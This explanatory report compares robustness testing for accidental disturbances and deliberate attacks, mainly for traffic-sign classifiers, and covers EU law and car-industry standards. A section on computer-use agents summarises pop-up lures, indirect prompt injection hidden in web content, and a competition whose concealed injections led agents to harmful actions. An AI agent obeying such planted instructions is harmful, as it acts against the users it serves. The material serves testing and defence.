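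Passing a random-noise test is weak evidence that a classifier will pass an attack test. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 3,000 noisy copies of a photograph at σ = 0.1. Its error rate at that noise level is then at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If its decision boundary were flat, the nearest error would be at least 0.31 away in Euclidean distance. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that distance changes each pixel value by about 1.4 steps out of 255, while the usual attack test allows 8. A curved boundary may bring errors closer still. Only smoothing turns the noise result into a guarantee, which covers only the smoothed classifier and changes within its certified radius.

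Passing a thorough attack test with small changes is good evidence that random noise of the same size will rarely cause errors on the images where the classifier passed. It is poor evidence about fog and low contrast, where the training that produces such a pass can lower accuracy by 30 percentage points.

None of these experiments compared fog with stickers on the same classifier, so they don't show whether the two failures that matter most for a stop sign are linked. There is little reason to expect a strong link, because fog shifts nearly every pixel value in a similar way, while a sticker strongly changes a few. A classifier can make errors on signs in fog but not on signs with stickers, or the reverse, so a maker who needs to know about both has to test both.

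## Which cases fall between disturbance and attack?

Fog is clearly a disturbance, and a sticker pattern computed to mislead a classifier is clearly an attack. Other cases are harder to place, because people cause disturbances too and attackers can imitate nature. It helps to ask whether anyone chose the input for its effect on the system, and whether the input's source responds when the system changes.

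An input chosen for its effect on the system is an attack. How to test for it depends on whether its source adapts when the system changes. If the source keeps producing the same kind of input after a software update, past examples are a fair guide to future ones, but if it adapts, testers have to search for weaknesses again. Gilmer and colleagues similarly distinguish a reactive defence, which adapts to attacks that have already happened, from a proactive one, which has to anticipate them.

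| Case | Chosen for its effect on the system? | Does the source respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti by someone who never thought of cars | no | no |
| Stop sign stolen for a bedroom wall | no | no |
| Safety poster that shows a stop sign | no | no |
| Stop sign hidden in a video advertisement | yes | yes |
| Shadow cast to mislead a classifier | yes | yes |
| Weight on the steering wheel that fools the attention monitor | yes | yes |
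| Interference from a faulty transmitter | no | no |
| Jammer aimed at a different receiver | no | sometimes |
| Pop-up copied from a published attack | yes | no |
| Web page tuned to win clicks from people | no | yes |

### Signs that people deface, steal or print

Most vandals who spray paint on signs are not thinking about cars. Graffiti styles change over time, but not in response to any classifier, so a car maker only has to keep its photographs of real graffiti up to date.

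Someone who steals a stop sign as a souvenir isn't trying to affect driverless cars. Better image recognition cannot make up for the theft, because the camera records a junction with no sign. Gilmer and colleagues point out that even a car with perfect sign detection has to cope with junctions where the sign is missing. If someone removes a sign so that driverless cars will run through the junction, the theft is an attack, although the camera records the same scene and the car has the same fallback, such as a map of junctions. But an attacker picks the junction where a missing sign does the most harm, rather than taking whichever sign is convenient, as a souvenir hunter does.

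Printed signs have misled cars both by accident and by design. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* describes a Tesla Model 3 using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, that kept braking in the middle of a road because of a billboard showing a stop sign. The billboard was meant to remind human drivers to stop for school buses, so it was a disturbance rather than an attack. Jalopnik notes that Tesla could probably train its cars to recognise such billboards, but the cars might then ignore a real stop sign standing in front of one.

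In 2020, Tesla's Autopilot reportedly mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and slowed the car. *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, records no harm. Burger King then built a burger giveaway around the error, according to The Next Web's *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (2020). The existing signs remained disturbances because Burger King had put them up to attract customers, but an identical sign put up to make Teslas brake would have been an attack.

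In *Attacking Tesla Model X's Autopilot Using Compromised Advertisement* (2021), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues caused the same kind of error on purpose. They inserted a stop sign into half a second of a McDonald's video advertisement and played it on a 42-inch television on a campus road. A Tesla Model X running on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. The car treated the sign as real, although its other sensors could have revealed that the sign had no depth. The demonstration used one car and one advertisement, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. An attacker who controlled an internet-connected billboard could change the picture after each update to the car's software.

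*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents patterns that look to people like logos or street art but that a classifier identifies as a particular traffic sign. An attacker could put them on a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle, where, unlike stickers on a real sign, they would break no traffic rules. The paper reports that the patterns also worked well against the sign-recognition systems of two leading car brands. Clothing worn with no intent to deceive can cause similar errors, since Gilmer and colleagues found that many shops sell shirts printed with speed-limit signs.

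### Attacks that imitate nature

Shadows occur naturally, but an attacker can also place them to mislead a classifier. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) use a program that darkens a triangle on a photograph of a sign to 43% of its original lightness, the average for shadows in a public image collection. The program searches for the triangle that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label, moving many candidates at once towards the best positions found so far. It needs access to the classifier's confidence scores but not to its inner workings.

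The search found a misleading shadow for 98.23% of the images in an American test set and 90.47% in a German one, after an average of 91 and 127 tries. Fainter shadows worked less often, with success rates of 72.71% and 66.73% when the shaded area kept 70% of its lightness.

The team then used a piece of cardboard to cast a shadow on a real "speed limit 25" sign outdoors and filmed it while moving closer. The classifier misclassified the sign in all 220 frames, and in 95.91% of them it classified the sign as "speed limit 35". The researchers marked the sign's position in each frame by hand, so the test did not cover software that has to find the sign first. The attack also needs one strong light source. In a dark stairwell, the team used a torch instead of the sun, and the classifier misclassified four signs in 95% to 100% of frames.

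Because the sun moves, the shadow of a fixed piece of cardboard can make cars misread a road sign at a chosen time of day. In a simulation timed for 8:30 in the morning, a classifier read a German "speed limit 30" sign as 80 from 8:28:07 to 8:30:06, so someone who inspected the sign at noon would see nothing wrong. Across eight signs, the effect lasted from less than a minute to several minutes.

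Zhong and colleagues also tested a defence by retraining both classifiers on images with random shadows, as a manufacturer might do to prepare for shadows from trees. When they ran the search again on the retrained classifiers, it still succeeded on 59% of the American images and 74% of the German ones, though it now needed an average of 850 and 465 tries, respectively. Shadows from trees are not chosen by a search, and the team does not report how often random shadows misled the classifiers before or after retraining, so it is unclear how much the defence helps against them.

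*Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (Etim, 2024) uses autumn leaves, which give an attacker plausible deniability because a leaf on a sign could have come from a nearby tree. A program added maple, oak and poplar leaves to photographs of five signs and tried different positions, sizes and rotations. The classifier misclassified the sign in 10 of the 15 combinations of sign and leaf. It misclassified the merge sign with every leaf, the stop sign only with the maple leaf, and the yield sign with none. The leaves were digital and covered up to half of the sign's area, so the result may not carry over to real leaves.

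A single leaf on a sign is poor evidence of whether someone put it there, but leaves on several signs can be much stronger evidence. Suppose a leaf that sticks to a sign lands in a harmful spot one time in 100. If five signs in a row each have one leaf, and the leaves landed independently, the chance that all five are in harmful spots is one in ten billion. A car maker can notice such a pattern only if its cars save images of the signs they pass.

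### The driver as attacker

Some cars check that the driver is paying attention, for instance by measuring the small forces a hand exerts on the steering wheel. A driver might hang a weight on the wheel so that the sensor registers a hand, then read messages on a phone. This is an attack because the driver chose the weight for its effect on the monitor, even though the driver owns the car and means no harm. If the maker adds a camera that watches the driver's eyes, the driver can look for glasses that defeat it. A driver who falls asleep with a hand resting on the wheel may produce the same sensor reading, but that is a disturbance because the driver wasn't trying to fool the monitor.

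Legal wording about "unauthorised third parties" poorly fits a driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to stop the monitor's warnings, as does a threat model that assumes the attacker is a stranger at the roadside. The driver has unlimited access and learns at once whether the trick works, because the warnings stop. The trick scores about zero on the ISO/SAE 21434 points scale, which means high feasibility. Testers could pay ordinary drivers for every way they find to prevent the warnings, and repeat the exercise after each update. Tests with tired or distracted volunteers measure a different problem, because those volunteers aren't trying to defeat the monitor.

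### Interference and jamming

A car may use satellite positioning and a map to check whether the next junction has a stop sign, as a backup for its camera. Satellite signals are weak when they reach the ground, so a faulty transmitter nearby can drown them out. The fault stays the same if the car maker fits a better receiver, but someone jamming the signal to make cars lose their position can respond with more power or a different frequency.

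A van driver might carry a jammer to stop an employer from tracking the van, and nearby cars might then be unable to determine their positions. The jamming is an attack on the tracker but a disturbance to the cars, because the driver did not choose it for its effect on them. Testers therefore have to say which system they mean before they classify a case. Past records may also be a poor guide to this disturbance, because the driver may buy a stronger jammer if the tracker's maker improves its receiver, and that would affect the surrounding cars more.

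### Agents that operate a computer

Some AI agents use a computer as a person would, through the screen, mouse and keyboard. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such agents cope with everyday trouble. It ran 369 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, such as changing a browser's default search engine, under each of nine changes to the screen or the computer, for a total of 3,321 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best existing agent in the comparison.

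| Change | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 24.2 |
| red stars scattered over the screen | 23.3 |
| subtitle across the screen | 22.8 |
| stray mouse click | 22.5 |
| lost internet connection | 22.0 |
| all windows minimised | 20.8 |
| second application open | 19.3 |
| screen image at half size | 11.7 |
| locked screen | 10.5 |
| pop-up window | 10.3 |

The average result across the nine changes is 18.1%, about a quarter lower than without them. The paper reports 18.74% because its average includes the undisturbed run. Three changes cause most of the drop, and two of them need careful interpretation. The agent did not know the password for the locked screen, so the right response was to ask for it, much as a car in dense fog should alert the driver.

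The pop-up is a borderline case because its standard text tells the reader to install an extension by clicking at particular screen coordinates, which these agents use but people rarely need. Sun and colleagues took the design from an attack built to lure agents, described in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024). In that study, agents clicked on the pop-ups 86% of the time, and their task success fell by 47%. The largest drop in a benchmark of accidents therefore comes from an attacker's design, although the benchmark's pop-ups do not adapt to the agent.

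Sun and colleagues also trained their own agent to withstand these changes. It completed 22.3% of the changed tasks, up from 18.1%. Since they took 128 training tasks from the same benchmark, some of that gain may not extend to new tasks.

The paper uses "adversarial robustness" unusually, to mean an agent's tendency to carry out high-risk tasks, such as illegal ones or ones that leak private data. Unlike in image research, a higher score is worse and nobody has to alter the input. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026) also confusingly calls the software layer that injects ordinary runtime faults "adversarial".

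For an agent, the closest match to a sticker attack is planted text. Planted text can give the agent a new goal, whereas a stray window may delay it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) defines indirect prompt injection as getting a language model to follow instructions hidden in outside content that it reads during normal work, such as a web page. The attack works because many applications give the model its developer's instructions and other people's text in one stream, with no reliable way to keep them apart.

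*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and the attack stayed concealed. About 3% of attempts succeeded overall, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. These rates describe single attempts by people who could see the whole conversation and try again, so they are not comparable with the drops in AgentHijack. At 0.5%, an attacker needs about 200 attempts on average, and can then reuse the attack that worked. Attacks that beat the most resistant models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

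Newer agents still struggle with everyday disturbances. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, six running on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8, on 207 web and mobile tasks with 42 kinds of noise. Noise reduced the share of tasks that an agent completed at least once in three tries by 13.8% to 78.6%, relative to runs without noise. It also led to harmful actions, even though no one had planted instructions. The Claude agent avoided unsafe actions in 98.6% of runs without noise but only 78.6% of runs with it.

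Wu and colleagues count a perturbation as noise "whether deliberately injected or naturally occurring". They include fake search bars and tiny close buttons, which website designers use to trick people. Many websites automatically test several versions of a page and keep the one that gets the most clicks. If agents become a large share of visitors, this process could select designs that mislead agents even if no designer had agents in mind. Testers would then need fresh samples after each update, as they would with an attacker.

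*ENVS* (2026) tries to keep sabotage out of its noise test by modelling the noise as a harmless second user of the same computer. The simulated user may not type or click in windows it did not open, may not touch files that affect the score, and may cause only problems the agent can undo in a few steps. These rules guarantee that every task remains possible, but they exclude some real accidents, such as the stray click in AgentHijack.

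### Should testers ignore causes?

Including everything that can go wrong, whatever its cause, has an argument behind it:

1. A classifier computes its answer from the pixels alone.
2. A tree's shadow and a cardboard shadow that produce the same pixels therefore get the same answer.
3. Testers want to know which answer the system gives.
4. So testers should collect inputs that cause errors and ignore where they came from.

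The first two steps are correct for any classifier that always gives the same image the same answer. The conclusion also holds for some of the work. An engineer repairing a known error can add the misread image to the test set without knowing who or what cast the shadow. A formal proof that no change within a limit alters the answer holds whatever causes the change.

The third step is too narrow, because testers also need to know how often an error will occur. Suppose that at any time one merge sign in 100,000 has a windblown leaf where it causes a misreading, and that one maker's cars pass ten million merge signs a day. The cars will misread about 100 signs a day, scattered across the country. If an attacker sticks leaves in the same spot on 20 merge signs along one motorway, and 2,000 of these cars pass each sign a day, the cars will make 40,000 misreadings a day on that motorway. Scher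 and Trügler mention an early proposal that adversarial examples are extremely improbable inputs. Where that is true, they will almost never occur by chance, but an attacker can produce them at will.

The cause also affects whether the error returns after a fix. If a maker retrains its classifier to read signs shaded by trees, the trees will keep casting the same sort of shadow. Zhong and colleagues' search, however, found new shadows that made retrained classifiers misread most images. Saved images can confirm the fix for tree shadows, but testers need to run a new search to check the fix against an attacker.

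The cause determines who has to act. If a branch hides a sign, the road authority can cut it back. If someone has planted a stop sign in a video advertisement, the billboard's operator has to secure its screen, and the police may have a suspect to find. A weight on the steering wheel is for the car maker and the driver to deal with. When nobody can tell whether a leaf blew onto a sign or someone stuck it there, the road authority can still remove it the same day, while the car maker checks its stored images for other signs with leaves in harmful spots.

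## What do laws and standards ask of each test?

The cause of a failure matters in European law too. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, broadly those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the official text, published as the European Commission's *Article 15*, paragraph 4 deals with accidental trouble and paragraph 5 with attackers:

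| | Paragraph 4 | Paragraph 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings | attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit weaknesses |
| Level | "as resilient as possible" | resilient, with solutions that suit the circumstances and risks |
| Measures | technical and organisational | technical |
| Examples | backups, fail-safe plans | defences against poisoned data and adversarial examples |

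Fog and faded signs belong under paragraph 4, and computed sticker patterns under paragraph 5.

Neither paragraph specifies a test or a pass mark. Suppose a company sells a road authority a system that reads camera images and sets the speed limit on a motorway. The system could count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes safety components for managing road traffic. The company has to decide how much fog to test the system in and how strong an attacker to assume. It must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and, under Article 13, the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that its tests support.

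These requirements do not apply yet. European lawmakers postponed them in July 2026, partly because the standards meant to help companies comply were late, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Danish Standards' notice *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the motorway system, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that these dates do not depend on when the standards are published, so companies should not plan on a further delay. Most systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the motorway system, must eventually comply even without such changes.

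### How much resilience?

The different wording of the two paragraphs could affect how much testing a company has to do. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that the text demands more for accidental causes than for attacks. They suggest this is because accidents are mostly within the company's control, while outsiders choose the attacks. This reason is weaker for fog, which no company controls, but a company can still photograph fog for a year and expect next year's to be similar. Even the stricter demand is limited, because other articles require companies to consider a system's purpose and the state of the art, balance the requirements against one another, and keep the remaining risk acceptable.

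That balance matters when a measure helps against attacks but lowers accuracy in bad weather, as adversarial training did in experiments by Ford and colleagues. If Nolte and colleagues read the text correctly, a company would struggle to justify such a loss by citing paragraph 5 alone.

The company also chooses how to measure accuracy, which can make a system look more robust than it is. Suppose a test set contains 900 common signs and 100 rare ones. Fog lowers accuracy from 99% to 98% on the common signs and from 80% to 50% on the rare ones. Accuracy over all 1,000 signs drops by 3.9 percentage points, but the average of the two groups' accuracies drops by 15.5 points. Nolte and colleagues want standards to specify how companies should choose a measure, and compare the problem to "fairness hacking", in which developers pick the measure that makes their system look fairest.

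Article 15 also requires consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle, without defining "consistent". Nolte and colleagues suggest that a score which varies little over time could qualify. This measure suits fog better than attacks. A system's accuracy in fog should stay the same if neither the system nor the fog changes, but its measured accuracy under attack can drop sharply when someone publishes a better attack, as happened to the k-winners-take-all network. A company that tests attacks only once, before release, could therefore report a steady score simply because it hasn't tried newer attacks.

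Two other gaps concern attacks. First, paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, although an insider who relabels 200 training photographs is easier to stop by restricting who may change labels than by changing the classifier. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether the duty includes organisational measures like this restriction.

The Act also does not define "AI specific vulnerabilities". Nolte and colleagues suggest imagining the AI model replaced by a program that follows rules written by people, and asking whether the weakness would disappear. A sticker pattern computed to fool one neural network would probably not work on the program, so that weakness is specific to AI. A bag over the sign would defeat both the model and the program, so it falls outside the part of paragraph 5 on AI-specific weaknesses, although it may be the easier attack.

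### A conflict over certificates

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which sets up certificates for digital products and services, uses "cybersecurity" in a wider sense than the AI Act. Its definition of a cyber threat covers any circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt a system. Nolte and colleagues point out that this includes accidents as well as attacks, which the AI Act covers in two separate paragraphs.

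Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system with a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. Suppose the motorway system is certified to protect images sent from camera to computer against alteration by either a loose cable or an intruder. The Cybersecurity Act treats both threats as cybersecurity, but Article 15 treats the loose cable as a matter of robustness. Article 42(2) doesn't cover robustness, so the company may have to prove the same protection again. If a court instead applied the Cybersecurity Act's wider definition to Article 15, the cable would fall under both the robustness and cybersecurity paragraphs, which set different levels of resilience.

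The damage is limited because a certificate must cover the requirement. A certificate for cables and passwords doesn't show that a sign reader can withstand stickers, so it should not count as evidence of that. The conflict is more likely to cause duplicated work and legal uncertainty than the approval of an untested sign reader.

The AI Act's split between robustness and cybersecurity is fairly new. Nolte and colleagues trace it through the drafting history. In 2019, ethics guidelines by an expert group advising the European Commission treated resistance to attack as part of "technical robustness and safety", and a 2020 Commission white paper still listed it under robustness and accuracy. The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, moved it to cybersecurity. Recital 27, in the final law's explanatory introduction, still uses the older meaning of robustness.

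### The European drafts

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. According to the European Commission, European standards bodies write a standard at the Commission's request, and the Commission then reviews it and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, authorities must presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirement, unless they can prove otherwise. Companies may comply in other ways, but then they must prove that their systems meet the requirement.

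The Commission requested separate standards for robustness and for cybersecurity, originally due by 30 April 2025. The cybersecurity standard is further along. CEN and CENELEC's draft, prEN 18282 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026), went out for comment on 7 May 2026. Its catalogue entry lists a publication date of 12 January 2027 and marks the draft as not harmonised, so following it does not yet create a presumption of conformity.

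The draft follows paragraph 5 closely. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The clause on testing that follows has about a page on adversarial testing, with separate headings for identifying relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, stating what the attacker knows, and setting acceptance criteria. These are the right subjects, because a score of 60% under attack means little unless the reader knows whether the testers could see inside the model and what score the company had agreed to accept.

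The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This definition doesn't require an attacker, so a little sensor noise that causes an error would qualify. A cardboard shadow across half a sign might not qualify, because the change is large. The draft's separate term "model evasion" covers any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, including the shadow. Testers who plan their work around adversarial examples could miss this kind of attack.

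The draft also defines cybersecurity risk as a combination of the size of a loss and the probability of the incident that causes it. Companies that use this definition will face an objection Cox raised about terrorism, that the probability of an attack isn't stable when attackers respond to defences. The testing clause may matter more in practice, since a company can describe how thoroughly it searched for weaknesses without guessing how often someone will attack.

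The draft does not cover conventional cybersecurity. A company could follow it completely and still be vulnerable to someone breaking into the computer and overwriting the classifier's answer, so the company needs other security standards as well. The draft also lets a company replace a technique it cannot reasonably apply if it justifies the alternative in its technical documentation. This flexibility makes sense for formal verification, which works for small networks but rarely for large ones, but it also means that two companies could both follow the standard while running very different tests.

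The robustness standard is at a much earlier stage. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, lists it as EN 18229-5 with a start date of 4 August 2026, though discussion of the subject may have begun earlier. *AI Act and Standardization*, a July 2026 overview of major standards from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, includes the parts of the same series on logging, transparency and human oversight, but not the one on robustness.

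The start date leaves about 16 months until the requirements apply to stand-alone systems. In that time, the working group has to draft the standard, collect comments and publish it, and the Commission has to review it. A company may therefore have a harmonised standard for sticker attacks before it has one for fog, although the Act's wording is stricter about fog. Different working groups write the two standards, so they will need to coordinate on cases such as leaves that someone may have stuck on a sign.

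### One series for both

International standards bodies have covered accidents and attacks together. The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (ISO/IEC, 2021), is an overview, and Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal verification. Part 3, on statistical methods, comes closest to the tests needed for systems that read signs in fog.

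Part 3 is still a draft, as far as public records show. The ISO/IEC text dates from 8 December 2025. Britain's standards body published an identical draft in February 2026 and lists it as current, and Finland's comment period closed on 6 April 2026. There is no sign yet of a change to the passages on attacks.

The draft sets out a fairly complete procedure for testing against disturbances. Engineers describe the operating domain, list the perturbations they expect, and fix thresholds before testing. They test each perturbation separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations. They check the network again when they move it to other hardware, because less precise arithmetic can change its outputs. They also keep testing in operation, more often where the risk is higher. For rare failures, the draft refers to the methods of Webb and colleagues and of Tit and colleagues, and requires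 engineers to fix a critical probability in advance.

Under the draft, a network counts as robust to a change in conditions if its performance drops by less than a set threshold. With a threshold of 8 percentage points, a sign classifier that falls from 98% to 92% accuracy in fog passes, and so does one that falls from 70% to 65%, although it misreads more than a third of the signs. The draft treats performance in normal conditions as a separate quality, so a company needs to set a minimum accuracy as well as a maximum drop.

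Under the draft, a system can also be robust by handing over control. Testers can then measure how reliably it detects a problem such as dense fog, instead of how well it reads signs in those conditions. This fits the fail-safe plans in Article 15(4), and American investigators are asking a related question about Tesla's warnings in poor visibility.

The draft gives attacks much less attention. It counts adversarial robustness as part of "in-domain robustness", a network's behaviour under unusual conditions within its operating domain. The clause on measuring it is one paragraph long. Testers set a maximum perturbation, create altered inputs with a method such as the fast gradient sign method or PGD, and report the share that the network gets wrong. The paragraph doesn't mention the attacker's knowledge, random restarts or adaptive attacks.

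A company could follow this paragraph and get a misleading result. One defence that Croce and Hein tested was almost twice as accurate under a version of PGD as under four attacks together. Either figure would satisfy the text, and a company has reason to prefer the higher one. Treating attacks as one more perturbation lets the same engineers reuse the same images and error rates, but it leaves out the threat model.

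### Where the American framework puts them

The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US standards institute NIST, also separates the two subjects, but less sharply than the AI Act. It is voluntary and organises its advice around the characteristics of trustworthy AI. It places robustness and accuracy under "valid and reliable". A separate heading, "secure and resilient", covers security, and the framework lists adversarial examples and data poisoning among the common security concerns. Another ISO/IEC standard, 25059, also treats robustness as part of reliability.

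NIST's framework defines a resilient system as one that can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes in its environment, whether or not they are deliberate. A sudden bank of fog could therefore come under either the heading for environmental disturbance or the one that covers attacks. This overlap does less harm than the one in EU law, because no certificate or legal duty depends on the heading.

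NIST asks organisations to evaluate and document each characteristic. For validity and reliability, they should record how far results hold beyond the conditions in which they developed the system. A company that tested sign recognition only in dry weather would have to say so. For security and resilience, they should evaluate the risks they identified when describing how people will use the system. The framework sets no failure rates or perturbation budgets, so two organisations can follow it and still produce results that aren't comparable.

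### The case for standards by use

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that no general standard can fix this, because "robust" has no meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and what might disturb it. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. An epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus, for example, may have little reason to test against attackers, while the maker of a self-driving car has a strong reason to do so.

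Their main example compares two published studies of networks that detect disease in medical images:

| | Kidney cancer in tissue images | Tuberculosis in chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Feared change | deliberate manipulation | different patients and hospitals |
| Test | six attack methods, each at three strengths | trained on Chinese images, tested on Chinese and American ones |
| Result reported | ability to tell diseased from healthy, and attack success rate | ability to tell diseased from healthy |

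Both systems classify medical images with similar kinds of network, but the tests have almost nothing in common. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that a standard has to guide developers toward the changes that matter for their own system.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows which tests two research teams chose, not which tests each system needed. The kidney images came from different sources for training and testing, so that system could perform poorly at a new hospital too, and someone could tamper with a chest X-ray. Still, the example shows that developers without guidance can test for one kind of failure and leave out the other. The two tests would also fall under different paragraphs of the AI Act, and so under different standards, although Tamponi and colleagues call both robustness tests.

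They criticise the ISO/IEC series for covering only neural networks and for treating them as if they were all alike. They also find a tension in what European institutions want. In a report, the Commission's research centre calls for a small number of standards that apply to all sectors yet are clear enough for specific uses. In its formal request, the Commission is more open to sector-specific standards and asks for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on choosing among them.

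Under their proposal, general standards would fix the terms and principles, and standards for each field would list the likely perturbations and how to test for them. The standards bodies would also run a public collection of methods, which they would update between editions of the standards and to which companies could propose additions. This would help with attacks in particular, because a list of attack methods goes out of date faster than a list of weather conditions. But companies would have an interest in proposing tests that their own products pass, so the standards bodies would need independent testers to check the proposals. Writing standards for each field would also take time, and the general standard on robustness is already late.

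### How the car industry divides the work

Cars are an example of a field with its own standards, and the AI Act applies to them only indirectly. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that motor vehicles belong to a group of products for which the EU relies mainly on the sector's own legislation to bring in requirements for AI. Unlike the motorway system, a sign reader inside a car would not have to meet Article 15 directly.

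Car engineers use different documents for different causes of the same error:

| Why the car misses a stop sign | Main document |
|---|---|
| a camera chip breaks | ISO 26262 |
| the camera works as designed but cannot cope with fog | ISO 21448 |
| an intruder sends false images to the car's computer | ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 |

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It sorts driving situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers test the known hazardous situations directly, for instance by driving past signs in artificial fog, and look for unknown ones with methods such as long road trials and random simulations. They aim to shrink both groups until the remaining risk meets the maker's criteria. For example, a maker that accepted at most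 one missed sign in 100,000 would need 300,000 independent cases without a miss under the 3/n rule.

ISO/SAE 21434 has no equivalent of that calculation. After rating the feasibility and harm of each attack, engineers decide how to treat the risk and then test the defences, for instance by hiring people to break into the car. The result depends on the testers' skill, so the documents have to record who searched for weaknesses, for how long and with what access.

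UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for selling cars in countries that apply the regulation. In the EU, it has covered all new cars since July 2024. A maker must have a system for managing cybersecurity over a vehicle's whole life, and must assess the risks and test its protections before an authority approves a new type of vehicle. The maker must also report to the authority at least once a year on what its monitoring has found, which suits a threat that changes after the car is on the road.

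Stickers on signs fit this division badly. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection against threats to a vehicle's electrical or electronic components, and a stop sign is not a component of the car, so a maker could argue that stickers are not its responsibility. But the regulation's example threats include tampering with the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a sensor on the gearbox. Stickers also tamper with what a sensor collects, though from farther away, and Kühr and colleagues rated such attacks in the style of ISO/SAE 21434.

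The driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel is harder to classify. ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, so the engineers who test fog can leave out the weight. The security team may leave it out too, because the driver owns the car and has not broken into anything, although the magnet example suggests that the regulation covers this kind of trick. Unless the maker assigns the case to one of the two teams, both can follow their own documents without anyone testing it.

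## How do both results enter one release decision?

A car maker is less likely to leave cases such as the steering-wheel weight untested if its safety and security teams analyse the car together before anyone plans a test. The release decision then needs both kinds of result side by side, with a limit for each.

### Hazards and threats on one list

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, join two procedures that car engineers already use. The safety procedure, from ISO 26262, rates each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in the situation where it can arise, and whether the driver could still prevent harm. The security procedure is the rating of harm and attack feasibility in ISO/SAE 21434. In the joint version, the teams define the system together, then work through its weaknesses one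 by one and ask both questions about each. Three of the five weaknesses they examined in camera systems look like this:

| Weakness of the network | Hazard | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| fails in unfamiliar conditions | the car misses an object and hits it | someone puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car |
| needs a lot of computing | the car brakes or steers too late | someone uses flickering lights to slow the processing |
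| gives implausible answers | the car swerves or brakes for a false obstacle | someone places an object with an unrealistic shape |

The same weakness can get different safety and security ratings. Pavlitska and colleagues judged implausible answers a fairly small safety problem, partly because a driver may be able to regain control, but a larger security problem. They assigned all the levels by their own judgement, without incident data or other experts. Their hazard entry for weak robustness lists only crafted inputs, although sensor noise belongs there too. Rating that hazard under the safety procedure then requires an estimate of how often the car is exposed to an attack, and attacks have no stable frequency.

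In its slides, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes its information security rules as a safety regulation and puts an assessment of the impact on safety first. EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.AR Issue 1, Amendment 1* (2025) suggests linked bow-tie diagrams as one way for safety and information security specialists to work together. A bow-tie has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. For a car's sign reader, the event in the security diagram could be "someone alters the camera's images". Its consequence, "the car misses a stop sign", could be the event in the safety diagram, which would also show causes such as fog.

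Slides from a business aviation association, EBAA (2025), add that every security measure must meet the safety requirements. If a car's computer rejects images that lack a valid digital signature, a faulty signing chip leaves the car without usable camera images. The safety team therefore has to analyse the security measure as it would any other part.

### A test plan for the sign reader

The plan below is for a car that must stop at stop signs. All the numbers are illustrative.

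| | Disturbance test | Attack test |
|---|---|---|
| Source of test inputs | recorded approaches to real stop signs in 12 conditions, such as night rain and moderate fog, from places and days absent from the training data | stickers, shadows and false signs that the testers design against this system, starting from published attacks |
| Sample size or search effort | 3,000 approaches per condition, each to a different sign | four people for 60 working days with full access to the model, then 30 track passes with each of the 20 best patterns |
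| Who runs the test | engineers who did not train the classifier | an outside security team that earns a bonus for each success |
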